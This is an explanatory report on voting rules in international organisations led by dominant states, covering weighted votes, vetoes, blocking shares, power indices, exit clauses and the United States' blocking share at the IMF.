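# Weighted voting, vetoes and sunset clauses in institutions led by dominant states

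## What do vote weights, vetoes and sunset clauses do, and how is voting power measured?

States set up international organisations by treaty to do work that crosses borders, such as lending to governments in trouble, running satellites, inspecting nuclear sites and authorising the use of force. The founders have to agree on how members will make decisions. One vote per state gives Luxembourg the same vote as Germany, while votes in proportion to wealth or population leave most decisions to a few governments. Founders have found many compromises between these rules, and have added vetoes, high majority thresholds and privileges that expire after a fixed number of years.

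Much of the bargaining depends on the leading state, the member with the most power in or over the institution, usually its founder or largest contributor. The United States is the leading state in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and China is the leading state in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A leading state's outside option, what it can do or obtain without the institution, tends to be strong. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, gives the example of Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international one.

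### From unanimity to weighted votes

Early diplomatic conferences gave every state an equal voice and bound no state without its consent. When the victors of the First World War drafted the Covenant of the League of Nations, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still held that international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous", as Zamora (1980) records in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*. But some international bodies had already departed from these principles. The Rhine navigation commission, which Zamora dates to 1804 and considers the earliest case of weighted voting, used it to choose a chief inspector. The technical unions of the nineteenth century adopted majority voting because unanimity was impractical, their remit was narrow, and the experts who ran them minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference gave the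 IMF and the World Bank weighted votes. A year later the San Francisco conference gave each state one vote in the UN General Assembly, and a veto in the Security Council to its five permanent members: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton 2010) treats the two conferences as the point where founders openly matched voting power to interest and influence. Developing countries objected to this in the 1960s and 1970s. After failing to win equal votes in the International Fund for Agricultural Development, they declared in 1976 that they would keep fighting for them in all other organizations.

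The best count of voting rules comes from Blake and Payton (2015). *Balancing design objectives* covers the founding rules of 266 organisations that states created between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. These figures are much simplified, because each organisation gets one entry, for the ordinary decisions of its highest body, and consensus has no category of its own. Weighted voting is concentrated in finance and commodities. In the paper's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted votes by 76 percentage points, regulating a commodity such as coffee or tin raises it by 30, and having a major power among the founders raises it by only eight. New organisations have adopted weighted votes less often since the late 1970s. A leading state that wants weighted votes outside finance and commodities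 therefore has fewer precedents than one might expect from the IMF's fame.

### Weights, thresholds and groups

Weighted voting is any rule that gives members different numbers of votes, whether based on contribution, population, usage or negotiation. IMF votes follow quotas, which a formula relates to the size and openness of each economy. Intelsat votes followed each member's use of the satellite system. Zamora describes an early body, the International Institute of Agriculture, whose members chose their own class of contribution and with it their number of votes. Founders rarely make votes strictly proportional to such measures. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes the usual compromise as giving small nations a larger share than their size would justify, but a smaller one than a large state's.

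Where votes depend on financial contributions, they cost poor countries more relative to GDP than rich ones. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) built a database of more than 60 international bodies since 1920. They find that IMF voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to their GDP, and that high-income countries hold 70% of the votes.

Basic votes, which every member receives equally whatever it pays, soften this. Their effect depends on whether the founders set them as a fixed number or as a share of the total. Most development banks gave each member a fixed number, which matters less whenever the bank sells more shares; the World Bank's directors voted in 1979 to raise the number to 500 alongside a general capital increase. The Asian Development Bank's founders instead set basic votes at 20% of the total, so that they grow with the capital.

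A supermajority is any voting threshold above half, such as two thirds, 75% or 85%. The European Union calls its version a qualified majority. The World Bank's main lending arm needs 75% of votes to increase its capital and 85% to amend its founding articles. Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two counts. For example, the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank affiliate that invests in private firms, can amend its articles only if three fifths of its members agree and those members hold 85% of the votes.

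Chambered voting sorts members into groups, each of which must agree or at least not object. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, has separate chambers for large consumers of the minerals, large investors, exporters and developing states. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole Council and no majority against it in any chamber. Three of the chambers have only four seats each, so three like-minded states in any one of them can block a measure that the other 33 Council members support.

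Posner and Sykes (2014) survey this variety in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* and find every major system unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the unsolved problem of designing rules that let a group decide efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests.

### A share of votes, a block and the power to carry

What a member can do with its votes depends on the threshold for a decision as well as on its share. A member has a blocking share if it can stop a supermajority decision alone, even though the text grants it no veto. It has the power to carry if it can pass a decision alone. If a decision needs a fraction T of the votes, a member can block it with any share above 1 − T and carry it with a share of at least T. Raising the threshold therefore makes blocking easier and carrying harder. At a threshold of 85%, for example,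 a member needs just over 15% of the votes to block a decision and 85% to carry it.

The effect of a vote weight depends on the decision rule, as ITER, the international fusion reactor project, shows. Forethought gives ITER's weights as 45.6% for Europe and 9.1% for each of the other six members. Under a simple majority, Europe could not pass or block a proposal alone, because the other six together hold just over half the votes, but it could pass one with any one partner. Under a two-thirds rule, Europe could block any proposal alone but would need three partners to pass one. In fact, ITER's members require unanimity for the budget, new members and much else, and Europe's larger weight makes no difference to those decisions.

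A veto is a named member's formal right to stop a decision alone. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one. A unanimity rule in effect gives one to every member. NATO acts only when all its members accept a decision, so Turkey was able to hold up its planning for operations over Libya in March 2011. The IMF's articles name no veto holder, but the United States can stop any decision that needs 85% of the votes because it has more than 15%.

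A veto and a blocking share have the same effect in any single vote, but a blocking share can be lost as the total number of votes grows. Suppose a member holds 16 votes out of 100 and a motion needs 85% to pass. The others have only 84 votes, so the member can block the motion alone. If new members then add ten votes, the member's share falls to 14.5% and the others, with 85.5%, can pass the motion even though the threshold hasn't changed. To keep its block, the member must acquire votes as fast as the total grows, stop the total from growing, or persuade the others to raise the threshold. A veto assigned to a named member isn't diluted in this way. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept the same veto while the UN has grown from 51 members to 193.

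Founders can also protect a group's share of the votes from dilution without giving anyone a veto. As Zamora describes them, the African Development Fund's original rules split 2,000 votes equally between the African Development Bank's members as a group and the outside donor states as a group. A donor that paid in more took votes only from other donors, so the African side's share did not shrink.

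### Clauses that set a time limit

Some founders settle a dispute over privileges by limiting how long the privileges last. A sunset clause ends a rule or privilege at a set date or event unless the members renew it. For example, the European Union changed its voting rules in November 2014, but any government could still ask for a vote under the old weights until the end of March 2017.

A review clause is only a promise to reconsider a rule later. The UN Charter put a general review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for its tenth annual session, but members have never held the conference and the veto remains. An interim agreement is a founding deal that obliges its parties to negotiate a permanent one later. Intelsat's 1964 agreements did this, and permanent ones replaced them in 1973. In practice, these clauses differ in what happens if members fail to agree. A sunset clause ends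 the privilege unless its holder wins support for an extension, while a review clause leaves it in place unless its opponents win support for a change. An interim agreement can work either way, depending on whether its terms stay in force during the negotiations.

### Measuring voting power: the Banzhaf index

Because the same share of votes can give a member much power or none, scholars have looked for a measure of power that takes into account the threshold for passing a decision. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published the best-known one in 1965. His index counts how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

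In 1958, West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes. The founders wrote these numbers into Article 148 of their treaty without giving a criterion for them.

The first step in computing the index is to list every possible set of members voting yes. Six members can form 64 sets, and 14 of those win by reaching 12 votes. The next step is to identify the decisive members of each winning set. A member is decisive if the total would drop below 12 without its votes.

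Luxembourg can be left aside at first, which reduces the winning sets to seven:

- The three large states alone have exactly 12 votes, and each of them is decisive.
- The three large states with either Belgium or the Netherlands have 14 (two sets). Each large state is decisive and the small one is not.
- Two large states with both Belgium and the Netherlands have 12 (three sets), and all four are decisive.
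- All five have 16, and any one of them could leave.

Each large state is decisive five times, and Belgium and the Netherlands three times each, for a total of 21. Putting Luxembourg back produces a second copy of each set, with one more vote and the same decisive members. Luxembourg itself could be decisive only if its partners had exactly 11 votes, which is impossible because all the other weights are even.

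| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Times decisive (of 42) | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 5/21 (23.8%) |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 3/21 (14.3%) |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg had nearly 6% of the votes but no voting power under this rule, because of how the weights combined with the threshold. If the founders had chosen a simple majority of nine votes, Luxembourg would have been decisive as often as Belgium, with an index of 10% for each. The plain 12-vote rule applied to measures proposed by the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other measures, the 12 votes had to come from at least four members, so Luxembourg could be decisive in one case, as the fourth state alongside the three large ones.

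The same list can be used to measure the power to block a proposal separately from the power to pass one. Removing West Germany makes 10 of the 14 winning sets lose, while adding it turns only 10 of the 50 losing sets into winning ones. With a threshold this high, a large state's votes served mainly to block proposals. West Germany could block a proposal with only Belgium or the Netherlands on its side, because the other four members then had just 11 votes. It could not do so with only Luxembourg, since the others still had 12, enough to pass it.

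Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published a rival index in 1954, and Payton cites both indices among the standard attempts to convert votes into a measure of power. Shapley and Shubik imagined members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. A member's score is the share of those orders in which its votes bring the total to the threshold. For the 1958 Council, the index gives each large state 23.3%, Belgium and the Netherlands 15% each, and Luxembourg again zero.

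Both indices measure power under the voting rules alone. Banzhaf's treats all 64 sets as equally likely, which they would not be in any real council, and neither index counts influence gained by drafting the proposal or bargaining before the vote. Standing alliances can also greatly change how much power members have. If France and West Germany always voted together, nothing could pass without their eight votes, because the other members would have only nine. Yet their combined share of power on the Banzhaf index is 10/21, slightly less than half.

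## Why do dominant states accept binding votes, and weaker states unequal ones?

A leading state that agrees to votes it can lose gives up some freedom of action, and a weaker state that agrees to unequal votes gives up the protection of unanimity. Joining is voluntary, so each side presumably expects to do better inside the institution than outside it. The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave the best-known account of this exchange in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements after major wars from 1815 onwards. In the institutional bargain he describes, the leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power, and weaker states accept its leadership instead of resisting it.

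### What each side hopes to gain

The case for the leader rests on four premises:

- Willing compliance is cheaper than compliance that the leader has to buy or compel each time.
- States regard a decision as more legitimate if they had a vote on it and the rules also bind the leader.
- Members of a standing institution share costs that the leader would otherwise bear alone.
- The leader's advantage will shrink, but founding rules are hard to change, so rules it writes now can protect its interests later.

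If these hold, the leader should accept losing some votes in exchange for an order that lasts. But two of them are open to doubt. The first concerns costs. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans point out in *Insuring the weak* that in many organisations the wealthy members pay most of the budget while the less wealthy decide how to spend it. The main donors have often responded by demanding vetoes or leaving. The second concerns rules that outlast the leader's dominance, which protect a declining leader only if it still likes their results. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2024) describes how the United States, under presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden, has increasingly challenged institutions it built itself.

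A leader may also give up votes more easily if it has informal influence, such as over an organisation's staff. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith model a secretariat that can slant its recommendations. The more expert the staff, the less they slant their advice and the less a larger vote share is worth to the leading state. But all members stay only if the staff are not too good at their job.

Weaker states have different reasons to accept unequal votes. The leader's decisions will affect them whether or not they join, so a small vote is better than none. If the leader can't pass a decision alone, it needs partners, who can ask for something in return. And if the institution starts to act against their interests, weaker states can leave, which limits what they stand to lose.

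The benefit a weak state gets from a leader's need for partners depends on the threshold and on who holds the other votes. A leader with 30% of the votes needs just over 20 percentage points more to reach a simple majority, and 55 more to reach 85%. High-income countries together hold 70% of IMF votes, so they can pass a simple-majority decision without the support of any poor country, but not a decision that needs 85%.

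Institutions sometimes combine supermajorities with exit rights. When states negotiated the International Fund for Agricultural Development, both developed and developing countries worried about the votes going to oil exporters. As Daßler and colleagues recount, the fund began with special majorities for some decisions and a right to withdraw.

### Voting without an enforcer

These arguments explain why states would sign, but a state that has signed can still refuse to carry out a decision it dislikes. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models this problem. In the model, members repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action, such as adopting a common standard, that works only if everyone takes part. Each member then gets the same benefit, but its cost varies from issue to issue, and only that member knows whether the cost exceeds the benefit.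 Founders choose the voting rule before they know which side of future issues they will be on.

In the two-member example, each member gets a benefit of 1 from joint action and bears a cost that is either low (0.5) or high (1.2). A low-cost member therefore gains 0.5 overall, and a high-cost member loses 0.2.

| Members in favour | Payoffs if both act | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 |
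| One | 0.5 and −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Neither | −0.2 and −0.2 | −0.4 |

If they disagree, acting still produces a joint gain of 0.3, while doing nothing produces zero. Since neither knows in advance who will be reluctant, both do better on average under a rule that they act whenever either wants to. This rule stands in for majority voting, because two members cannot form a majority short of unanimity. In a larger group, the same reasoning can lead to actual majority voting. Suppose ten members face a high cost of 1.8. If seven are in favour, they gain 3.5 and the other three lose 2.4, so acting is worthwhile. If only six are in favour, they gain 3.0 and the other four lose 3.2, so it is not. The efficient threshold is therefore seven out of ten.

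After the vote, the outvoted member in the two-member case has a reason to refuse, because it loses 0.2 if it goes along and nothing if it doesn't. If it refuses, the action fails, and its partner, which has already contributed 0.5, ends up with a loss. Unanimity avoids this because no member ever has to act against its own interest, but it gives up the joint gain of 0.3 every time the two disagree.

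What can keep an outvoted member in line is the prospect of future cooperation, which Maggi and Morelli assume would end for good after a defection. They measure its worth with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's. All future rounds together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 4 when δ is 0.8. The outvoted member complies if

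gain from defecting ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average payoff per round.

Suppose that each member is equally likely to be for or against any action, independently of the other. Both want the action a quarter of the time and they disagree half the time, so the efficient rule gives an average joint payoff of 0.4, or 0.2 each. Defecting also gains 0.2, so the outvoted member complies only if δ is at least 0.5. Below that, the efficient rule can't be sustained and unanimity is the best they can do, although it gives each only 0.125 per round.

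A low discount factor can reflect short-sighted leaders, unstable governments, or an organisation that meets so rarely that the next decision is far off. Majority rule should therefore suit organisations that meet often and whose members have stable governments. If an organisation cannot sustain the efficient threshold, a higher one helps only when it requires unanimity, because an outvoted member gains just as much from defecting whether 60% or 90% of the others voted against it. An 85% rule must therefore have some other purpose, such as giving one large member a blocking share.

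Maggi and Morelli derive several further results:

- Members with similar preferences can sustain majority rule more easily, because their cooperation is worth more. In the two-member example, the required δ falls from 0.5 towards 0.44 as their preferences converge.
- An organisation that handles both sensitive and technical issues may do best with unanimity for the sensitive ones and majority rule for the rest. The EU's use of unanimity in foreign policy fits this.
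- Payments to the outvoted members make majority rule easier to sustain, but only up to a point. The winners must be willing to pay up afterwards, and supporters of an action may vote against it to collect the money.
- Growing organisations may switch from unanimity to majority rule, but never back.

The last result fits the EU and the International Organization for Standardization. It fits less well with *What Consensus?*, in which Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread, abrupt rise in decisions by consensus. Consensus is not quite the same as unanimity, but it also lets a determined objector hold up a decision.

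### Unequal members

The model assumes that all members are equally likely beforehand to end up on the losing side, and that each would lose as much as the others if cooperation ended. Neither assumption holds for a leading state and its partners.

Even among equals, a one-sided rule is possible but fragile. In the two-member example, a member that must always do what its partner wants averages 0.075 per round, which is better than nothing, so it would join. But when it disagreed, it would comply only if δ were at least 0.73, compared with 0.5 under the efficient rule. A weaker state may therefore have good reason to accept unequal votes at the founding but disobey them later.

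Maggi and Morelli suspect, but do not prove, that when some members are more powerful because they have less to lose from a break-up, the best rule sometimes gives a veto only to them. A change to the example shows how. Suppose the leader could secure 0.15 per round on its own if cooperation ended. Under the rule that both act whenever either wants to, membership is worth only 0.05 more to the leader than leaving, so it complies when outvoted only if δ is at least 0.8. Under unanimity it gets 0.125, so it would rather leave. If only the leader has a veto, it gets 0.25 and never has to act unwillingly, while the follower complies if δ is at least 0.73. When δ is between 0.73 and 0.8, the leader's veto is therefore the only one of these three rules under which both members stay and comply. Below 0.73, the follower does not comply under that rule either.

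Caro-Burnett (2022), in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, develops a full model with unequal members. If the members are very patient, fixed voting weights achieve the efficient outcome. If they are less patient, the best weights vary at random, which Caro-Burnett likens to rotating seats. In an application to the UN, where the founders design the rules for their own benefit and give no weight to other members' welfare, the best arrangement is a council with permanent veto holders and rotating members, as in the Security Council. This result holds for certain parameter values that Caro-Burnett chose to resemble the UN's creation. It shows that such a council can be a rational choice for its founders, but it does not show that the council serves everyone else.

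### How high to set the threshold

Maggi and Morelli ask whether outvoted members will comply, while Posner and Sykes are more concerned with how often members will be outvoted and what it takes to reach a decision. As Forethought quotes them, a higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. Unanimity prevents exploitation but lets any member hold out for a favour.

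With weighted votes, this trade-off differs for each member. If decisions require 85% of the votes, a leader with 20% can block any of them, just as it could under unanimity. Raising the threshold to 95% would give the leader no more protection, but would let any member with more than 5% block decisions the leader wants. The leader should therefore prefer a threshold just above 80%. A member with 2% can block a decision at the 85% threshold only if it finds allies with another 13% or so. Leaders and followers may thus agree that a supermajority is desirable but disagree about the threshold.

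Posner and Sykes propose a different solution, quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. A state that cares strongly about an issue can therefore buy more influence over it. In theory this would let a group decide efficiently while protecting a minority with strong interests. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too new or unusual to be adopted soon. If states paid in money, rich ones would also still find votes easier to afford.

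### When the leader can act alone

A veto gives a state less influence over a leader that can act outside the institution. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), by the political scientist Erik Voeten, analyses this for a superpower that can act alone or with its allies. Another permanent member that vetoes the superpower's proposal may not prevent the action, so it has to compare the proposed resolution with what the superpower would do without one. If it believes the superpower would go ahead anyway, it may accept a resolution that it would have vetoed had the alternative been no action.

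Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) focuses on the decision to join. Some states have what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power", the ability to proceed without others, and by using it they can remove the status quo that the others preferred. Mexico, one of his cases, sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had obtained one. Once Canada, its competitor, had better access to the American market, Mexico could no longer preserve its earlier position by staying out. If Gruber is right, a weak state's signature does not prove that it gains from an institution, since it may have signed only because being left out would be worse.

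Such members are likely to be unhappy, and a change of government at home may bring this into the open. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, a later chapter on European monetary cooperation, Gruber (2005) asks whether unequal power and the threat of domestic turnover help explain why so many new institutions are flexible.

Outside options also matter when members want to change the votes. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Phillip Lipscy argues that voting shares follow shifts in power more quickly where institutions face competition. He compares the World Bank and the IMF, which have nearly the same members and similar voting rules. A dissatisfied state can give or get development money through many other channels, but it has few substitutes for the IMF in a currency crisis. Lipscy finds that the Bank has adjusted its shares more readily than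 the Fund, which suggests that a rising state needs alternatives to the institution as well as growing economic weight.

Weak states' bargaining power also depends on timing. Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, finds that weak EU members do badly in routine bargaining over the distribution of gains but have more leverage when a major reform such as enlargement is at stake. A leading state that needs every member's consent for a new treaty has to listen to members whose votes it can ignore in an ordinary year.

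### Exit clauses as insurance

The right to leave gives weaker states a legal outside option, whatever it is worth in practice. Daßler and colleagues treat it as insurance against later decisions that favour the powerful. Their model has a core group that can win votes and a weak group that cannot. Suppose the weak group gains 5 from the institution's original policies, and would end up with a loss of 3 if it left without a legal right to do so. If it has neither a veto nor an exit right, the core can push through policies that take 8 from it. The weak group then stays at a loss of 3, because leaving would be no better. If it has the right to leave without loss, the core can take only 5, and if it has a veto, the core can take nothing.

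The weak group would refuse to join on the first terms, so the core has to offer some protection. It prefers to offer an exit right because it would lose more under a veto. If the core took the full 5, the weak group would gain nothing from joining either. Daßler and colleagues reply that in practice, norms and incomplete information would keep the core from taking everything. In the model, no formal safeguard is necessary if members are strongly tempted to break away after others have committed, because the core must then treat the weak group well anyway.

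*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, quotes an adviser to the State Department on the IMF's voting rules in 1944. The adviser observed that small nations could withdraw if the Fund neglected their interests, and that this "acts as a brake" on members with many votes. Poland left the Fund in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965.

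To test the theory, the three political scientists combined Blake and Payton's data on voting rules with data on withdrawal clauses in founding treaties. They expected withdrawal clauses to be more common in organisations where members can be outvoted, and most common in those with weighted votes.

| Founding voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
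| Majority, equal votes | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

These 264 organisations date from 1944 to 2014. A logistic regression estimated the probability that an organisation has an exit clause, controlling for the founders' inequality in power, differences in their UN voting, the number of members, the subject area and other factors. Missing data reduced the sample to 171 organisations. The estimated probability is about 40% under unanimity and almost 70% under other rules. In a separate estimate, exit clauses are 26 percentage points more likely under majority voting with equal votes than under unanimity, and 34 points more likely under majority voting with weighted votes. Exit clauses were also more common where the founders were more unequal in power, but not where their UN votes differed more. The published version, *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and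 Huysmans, 2024), covers organisations founded up to 2005 and again finds that vetoes and exit rights act as substitutes.

The pattern counts against a rival explanation, that states want exit clauses simply because the future is uncertain. A state that fears a shock to itself alone should want a way out under any voting rule. But Daßler and colleagues do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at the same time. Weighted votes are also concentrated in banks and funds, which may need withdrawal clauses anyway, to settle what happens to a departing member's capital. Controlling for finance only partly addresses this. And if Gruber is right that powerful states can change the status quo by going ahead without others, a weak state that uses its legal right to leave may not regain its earlier position.

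### Predictions

These theories lead to different expectations about how institutions behave, and some of them can fail:

- Leading states should insist on a veto or a blocking share where the stakes are high, and accept majority votes on routine matters. A leader that let others outvote it on the use of force would be strong evidence against Maggi and Morelli's account.
- The strongest protection should go to states that could most easily manage without the institution. A founder that badly needs other states' money or participation should settle for less.
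- A leader that can act alone should get favourable terms, and any votes it gives up should buy something it cannot easily get by itself, such as wide membership. Intelsat offers a test.
- Where members have alternatives, voting shares should keep up with changes in economic weight. Where they have none, a rising state should wait a long time for its votes, however fast its economy grows.
- If Ikenberry is right, a declining leader should defend the rules it wrote. The alternative is that it uses them to obstruct. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024), in *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates*, studied twelve challenges by dissatisfied powers and found that a state's ability to block decisions affects how it challenges an institution. Reforms that grant or remove blocking rights could therefore change whether such a state fights from inside or outside.
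- Weaker states should demand exit rights mainly where others can outvote them, and should seldom have to use them. This is the hardest prediction to test, because an exit clause that restrains the leader and one that has no effect at all may both go unused for decades.

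## How has the United States kept a blocking share at the IMF?

The United States holds about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF, 1.5 percentage points more than it needs to block the Fund's most important decisions. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. But China has only about 6% of the votes. Members can change these shares only by a vote weighted by the existing shares.

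### From a quota to votes

A member's quota is the sum it must contribute to the Fund. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and accounts for most of its votes. The Fund measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset it created.

A formula suggests what each member's share of the quotas should be. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, a study for Boston University, set out the current version, which dates from 2008:

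calculated quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total:

- GDP is a blend, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries.
- Openness adds up a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world.
- Variability measures how far its receipts and capital flows swing around their trend, as a sign of how exposed it is to a payments crisis.
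- Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs.

The exponent, called the compression factor, narrows the gap between large and small members. A member 100 times as large as another before compression is about 79 times as large afterward. The Fund then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

The IMF's quota formula only guides negotiations. In 1944 the founders chose variables and weights that would reproduce shares the major economies had already agreed on. Since then members have mostly allocated new quotas in proportion to old ones, so actual shares have diverged from calculated ones. The United States has a calculated quota share of 14.8% and an actual share of 17.4%.

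To turn quotas into votes, the Fund gives each member one vote per SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal portion of the basic votes. These make up 5.502% of all votes, and the Fund has 191 members, so

vote share = 94.498% × quota share + 5.502% ÷ 191.

Converting quotas into votes reduces the United States' share from 17.43% to 16.5% and increases the shares of small members. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes, but Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts its total at 4,459, so nearly a third are basic votes.

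The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists 831,407 votes for the United States, or 16.53%, followed by Japan with 6.16% and China with 6.09%. These shares have hardly changed since, because no general quota increase has taken effect. Some publications, including the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022), give the American quota share of 17.43% as its share of votes, which overstates its blocking margin. By the conversion above, the United States needs a quota share of just over 15.8% to keep its blocking share of votes, so it can lose only about 1.6 points of quota share.

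More basic votes would also reduce the American share. Basic votes made up 11.3% of the total at the founding and rose to about 16% in the late 1950s, as new members joined without a general quota increase. Later quota increases reduced them to 2%, until the 2008 reform raised them and fixed their share of the total. The United Nations and some experts want to raise them again. With today's quotas, the United States would keep its blocking share if basic votes returned to 11.3%, with about 15.5% of the votes. It would lose its blocking share if they returned to 16%, which would leave it with about 14.7%.

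### The thresholds, and how the top one rose

The Fund uses three thresholds, although its executive board usually acts by consensus.

| Votes needed | Decisions | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Loans and most policy decisions | 50% |
| 70% | Some financial and disciplinary matters, such as the rates charged to borrowers | More than 30% |
| 85% | Quotas, the quota formula and amendments to the founding articles | More than 15% |

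The United States is the only member that can block a decision alone, and it can do so only for those in the last row. To vote down a loan, it needs partners with another third of the votes. Other members can also block decisions by combining their votes. The euro area and the United Kingdom together hold 26.5% of quotas, or about 25.6% of votes, and developing countries hold about 40%.

The United States could not block any decision alone today under the Fund's original rules. The largest majority required for a decision was at first 80%, so a member needed more than 20% of the votes to block one. As the American share fell, members raised that majority to 85%, so a member now needs more than 15%. The higher threshold also helps European countries, which together can now block a decision even if some of them, holding a tenth of all votes, vote the other way.

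Under the four-fifths rule, the United States had to pay for more than a fifth of the votes to keep its veto. The higher threshold let it keep the veto with a smaller share. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States chose to let its share decline, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment while preserving its power to block major decisions.

The World Bank has a similar arrangement. According to its *United States* page, the United States held 16.05% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026. This is enough to block amendments to the founding articles, which need 85% of the votes, but not capital increases, which need 75%. If amendments needed only 80%, the United States could not block those alone either.

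### Why the other members cannot dilute it

At the IMF, almost every decision that would dilute the American share needs 85% of the votes. As the economist Nogueira Batista, quoted by Colodenco and colleagues, puts it, "veto power is used to protect veto power." Members need the 85% majority to redistribute quotas or adopt a new formula for them. To change the basic votes or lower the threshold, they have to amend the articles, which also requires the approval of three fifths of the members.

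The other members might instead try to increase their own quotas while the American quota stays the same. If they all raised their quotas by 50%, the American share of votes would fall to about 11.7%. But according to the IMF (2025), no member's quota increase in the round now under way takes effect until members with at least 85% of total quotas have consented. The other members have at most 82.6%, so they cannot reach that threshold without the United States.

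Admitting new members dilutes the US blocking share, but slowly, because the IMF gives each newcomer a quota in the range of existing members of similar size and characteristics, and nearly all the large economies already belong.

### The 2010 reform and the wait for Congress

In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas and shift shares towards emerging economies. They tied the increase to an amendment on the election of the executive board, so the whole package needed 85% of the vote.

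The United States gave up very little in the reform. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) reported that total American commitments would not rise, because the United States would only move money into its quota from the New Arrangements to Borrow, a supplementary fund to which some members lend. Its share of votes would fall slightly, from 16.75% to about 16.5%, and it would keep its blocking share. Even so, the executive branch and Congress took five years to agree, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment by 21 January 2016. Without the United States, those members would have had only about 77%, and the reform would have failed.

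The United States never voted against this reform, and its negotiators had agreed to it. But American consent required an act of Congress, and Congress did not pass one. Models of voting usually treat each member as a single decision-maker, but here Congress could, by doing nothing, hold up what the negotiators had agreed.

The delay also held up the fifteenth review of quotas, which the IMF had promised to complete by January 2014. The IMF's *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors* records that in February 2016 the governors expressed regret that they had missed the legal deadline of 15 December 2015. They closed the review in February 2020 without increasing quotas.

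### An increase without realignment

For the sixteenth review, the United States proposed raising every quota by the same percentage, which would leave shares unchanged. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, reported in its *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023) that Washington would consider a realignment of shares only if China respected "the roles and norms of the IMF" and worked to strengthen the monetary system. Many other members would have supported a realignment alongside the increase, according to an IMF account quoted by Context.ph. In December 2023 the governors approved a uniform increase of 50%, from about SDR 476 billion to SDR 715 billion. Colodenco and colleagues call an increase with no redistribution unprecedented in recent history.

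Congress has not approved this increase either. In May 2026 the Fund's board extended the deadline for members' consent by six months, to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok that the administration was still working to secure approval (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*). He also called the Fund's resources sufficient. A wish to protect the American blocking share cannot explain the delay, because this increase would leave that share unchanged.

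The seventeenth review was supposed to deal with the realignment. Members asked the board to develop options by June 2025, possibly including a new formula. The board missed that date, and the ministers who advise the Fund asked instead for general principles by April 2026. The IMF (2026) published these as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. They call for quota shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members. They also call for gradual reform that avoids "excessive change" for any member in a single review. They contain no formula, figures or timetable.

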